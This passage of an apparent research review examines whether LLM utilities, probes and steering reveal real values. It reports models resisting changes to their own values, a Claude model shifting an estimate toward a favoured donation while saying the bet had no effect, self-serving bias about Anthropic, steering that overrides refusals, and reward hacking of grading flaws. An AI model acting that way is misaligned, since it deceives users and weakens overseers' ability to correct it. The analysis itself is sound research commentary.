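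Mazeika and colleagues then gave the models each outcome on its own and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility from the activations. The probes predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models.

Some of that improvement must come from better labels, because a small model that chooses almost at random has no stable preferences for a probe to predict. The probes' accuracy also approached that of the directly fitted utilities as models grew, which is more informative because the same noise in the choices affects both methods. But a wider model also gives the probe more inputs, and the probe may only be detecting kinds of outcome. Almost anyone would rank a windfall above an asteroid strike, so a probe that detects disasters will predict many of a model's preferences even if the model has no separate representation of how desirable an outcome is.

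### Shared preferences, including troubling ones

The fitted utilities became more alike as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping pre-training data is the cause. Similar assistant training could also explain it, since all 23 models had received some. Noise probably contributes too, because the utilities of a weak model that answers erratically won't correlate strongly with those of any other model.

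The shared preferences were mixed. More capable models ranked outcomes lower when those outcomes would give an AI coercive power. But they also had a stronger preference against having their own values changed, and some of their trade-offs between lives were disturbing.

To measure these trade-offs, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives or amounts of wellbeing. For each group, they fitted the curve

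U(N) = a·ln N + b

where N is the quantity, a is how strongly utility responds to it, and b is the utility of a single unit. They then worked out how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios are easy to over-interpret. If two countries have the same a, the number of lives in one that equals a single life in the other is e^(gap in b ÷ a). With a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 when a = 1 and 12 when a = 0.2. A slight preference between countries can therefore make a model seem to value one nationality twelve times as highly as another if its choices depend little on the number of lives. Ignoring the number of lives would be a serious fault in a system that makes medical or military decisions, but it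 is a different fault from favouring Japanese people.

### Does forcing a choice create the preference?

*Utility Engineering* gave its models no option to rate two outcomes as equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much this matters by asking GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, much as *Utility Engineering* had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries.

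Other models also choose neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances. When asked to state their preferences, they gave one of these two answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Mazeika and colleagues can partly answer this, because they looked at what models do when they have no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities fitted the answers much better after this step. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between countries, it should therefore have given them all about the same utility, but it didn't. Mazeika and colleagues also expected that it might deny any preference if asked outright. The ranking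 was not an accident of wording either, since utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings and labels, and prompts that began with long extracts of software code.

This answers the objection that the preferences are noise, but it doesn't show that they are strong. Someone who is happy with either tea or coffee might still say "tea" every time if forced to choose. Those answers would be consistent and fit a utility function very well, but we would learn little from them about how strongly the person prefers tea. The neutral answers aren't conclusive either, because developers may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal. We can decide between the forced choices and the neutral answers by testing which predicts what a model does in other situations.

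### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and smaller ones did so less often. This is the best evidence that preferences and decisions match more closely as models get larger. But the questions still elicit stated preferences, only without options labelled A and B.

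Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used a more demanding test. They fitted utilities for seven models, and the resulting rankings predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. Then they had each model write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

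The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first of each pair of conditions, leaving out ties.

| Conditions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
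| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome produced no reliable gain in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, although the models clearly could write better when urged to. The study can't trace the effect of size because its models come from six developers and include one with only 9 billion parameters, but the stronger models also showed no sign of working for what they prefer.

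The last row of the table matters more for human value concepts. Models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So harm affected the quality of the models' work, but their finer rankings of outcomes did not. The outcomes in the first row may have been too similar. In three of the four subject areas, both outcomes saved lives and differed only in the nationality, religion or species of those saved. A model could have a strong preference for saving lives and still write equally well for either outcome.

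Values can have more influence when the model only has to change its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate below 40 million would send the donation to the good cause. In its summarised reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million, then lowered this in stages to 36 million while stating that the bet had no effect.

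Some of the values were less admirable. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases are small. They also developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than its rivals.

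The two studies are compatible because their settings differ. Changing one number is enough to secure the donation, whereas a competition entry has to be better throughout. The difference between a good cause and a bad one is also larger than the difference between saving people of two nationalities. A probe that predicts forced choices therefore has to be tested again in any setting where a safety team wants to use it.

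### Steering as a causal test

These experiments observe behaviour from outside, so they can't show whether the concept that a probe reads had anything to do with it. Steering can, because it changes the activations themselves, from h to

h + αw

where w is the probe direction and α is the strength, which can be negative. If w represents courage and the model uses it, a positive α should make braver choices more likely. A random direction of the same length should have no such effect. Even a clear result shows only that the direction *can* influence the model, since a hard push may create activations that no ordinary text would produce.

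Zhang and colleagues steered six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters along their directions for ten values, which include equality, courage and curiosity. They compared the effect on three kinds of question:

- **Abstract interpretation:** whether a general description concerns the value.
- **Concrete judgement:** whether an event involves it. In one story, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, which involves curiosity although the word never appears.
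- **Decision:** which of two actions to take, such as searching for treasure or going home safely.

Steering towards a value made the models more likely to recognise it in events and to choose the action that fitted it. But the average answer on the abstract descriptions stayed at about 50 per cent, however strong the steering was. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors that steering cannot easily move.

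They also point to a simpler explanation, which is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions. If steering multiplies the odds of a "relevant" answer by 2.7, an answer with a probability of 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent. But one at 99 per cent rises only to 99.6 per cent, and one at 1 per cent only to 2.7 per cent. If half the descriptions start at 99 per cent and half at 1 per cent, the average moves from 50 to about 51 per cent, which would be hard to see on a graph. Zhang and colleagues had removed the events and decisions on which a model was already nearly certain, so steering could shift the answers to the remaining ones much further. The contrast between abstract and concrete questions may therefore come from how they selected the examples.

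The results on decisions matter more for alignment because they link a readable value to a choice. But they don't show that the models hold the value when nobody is steering them. A prompt that mentioned curiosity might also make a character go looking for treasure. All six models are small and behaved alike, so the study can't show whether values have more influence in larger ones.

### Steering a model's own preferences

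Gilg and colleagues started instead from a model's choices and looked for the direction behind them. They trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers a task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes on a separate text-embedding model, which encodes only what a task is about, did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

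They then showed Gemma two tasks, adding the preference direction to the activations at the words of one and subtracting it at the words of the other. Gemma chose the first task about 1 per cent of the time at one extreme of steering strength and about 99 per cent at the other. The strengths were small, at most 6 per cent of the typical length of the activations. Steering worked about as well when one of the tasks was harmful, while a random direction had no effect. These results are much stronger evidence than a good correlation that the preference direction affects the model's choices.

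An earlier report of this research, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that steering shifted Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model had no firm preference. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31, close to where probes predict preferences best, but Gilg and colleagues found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. Since a concept may be easiest to read at one layer and have most influence at another, a comparison of model sizes that uses only the best layer for reading could miss a change in how the concept affects the model's behavior.

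When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along the preference direction in open-ended conversation, the "evil" persona became more evil. Under the default assistant, the same steering could override refusals of harmful requests. The direction therefore doesn't represent goodness, and a developer who turned it up hoping for a better-behaved model could get one that is more willing to help with anything. The direction also isn't specific to the assistant. A probe trained on the assistant's choices correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, although the two personas' preferences correlated at −0.15.

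Steering therefore shows that a direction representing what the current persona wants can control a model's choices. Safety teams would like the human concept of harm to control those choices, whichever persona is active. The evidence can't show whether scale makes this more likely, because it covers only two models, from different families, and the main steering result comes from one of them.

### What later training has to work with

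The hope behind both Wentworth's and Law's versions of alignment by default is that assistant training mostly connects behaviour to concepts that pre-training has already produced. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers some support. In that paper, probes were trained on the base version of Gemma-3-27B to predict what the assistant version would prefer. On topics left out of training, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for probes on the assistant itself and 0.35 for a small model that only encodes the meaning of sentences.

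The base model therefore already had much of the information that predicts the assistant's preferences. Assistant training added the most information about preferences on harmful requests, other safety topics, maths and coding, all of which developers concentrate on. It is less clear whether the base model's information represents what the character it is currently writing wants, or only describes tasks in detail, in which case later training may turn some of those descriptions into likes and dislikes.

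Base models also behave partly like assistants before anyone trains them to. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three of them, with 0.5, 7 and 9 billion parameters, and found that they refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, while their chat versions refused 90 per cent. Each model belongs to a different family, so the results don't show how size affects refusal. Some of the refusals may also be imitations of chatbot conversations in the pre-training text. The assistant may not refuse through the same mechanism as its base model, because Du and colleagues found that removing a base model's refusal direction from the assistant left its refusals almost unchanged.

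Training documents about AI also seem to affect how a model behaves. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes two experiments on this. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on documents about Claude exploiting flaws in how it is graded, and the model then exploited such flaws more often. The effect shrank after basic assistant training but didn't disappear. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that pre-training on synthetic documents about aligned or misaligned AIs can change how aligned a model is after later training. We would expect both results if a model can connect its own behaviour to a concept it has read about.

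Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report a more direct success in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

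This pattern makes sense if the models already had a concept of acting well. Advice and explanations would then strengthen the link between that concept and the model's behaviour, while practice on near-copies of the test could teach a habit that works only on that test. But the experiments measured behaviour, not activations. The advice may instead have taught the models new, broader habits.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), however, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a clear concept of good behaviour were enough for training to generalize well, these failures should be rare in a model as capable as Claude. Either the concept is less clear than it seems, or training often fails to connect Claude's behaviour to it.

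Changing what a model says it prefers is much easier. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, played by a larger Llama model. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new pairs of options rose from 73 to 91 per cent. But its answers to open-ended questions followed the new preferences no more closely than they had followed the old ones. It named its highest-utility option 30 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent before training.

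A developer could try to make a model act on the concept of harm that a probe finds by rewarding the model whenever the probe gives a good reading. But a probe used as a training target may stop tracking its concept, because the model can learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour. It would be safer to keep the probe out of training and use it to check the result. Researchers could give several sizes of base model from one family the same alignment training, then steer each along its harm direction and measure how much its decisions change in situations the training didn't cover. If steering changed decisions more in larger models, those models would be acting on their concept of harm more, and not just representing it more clearly.
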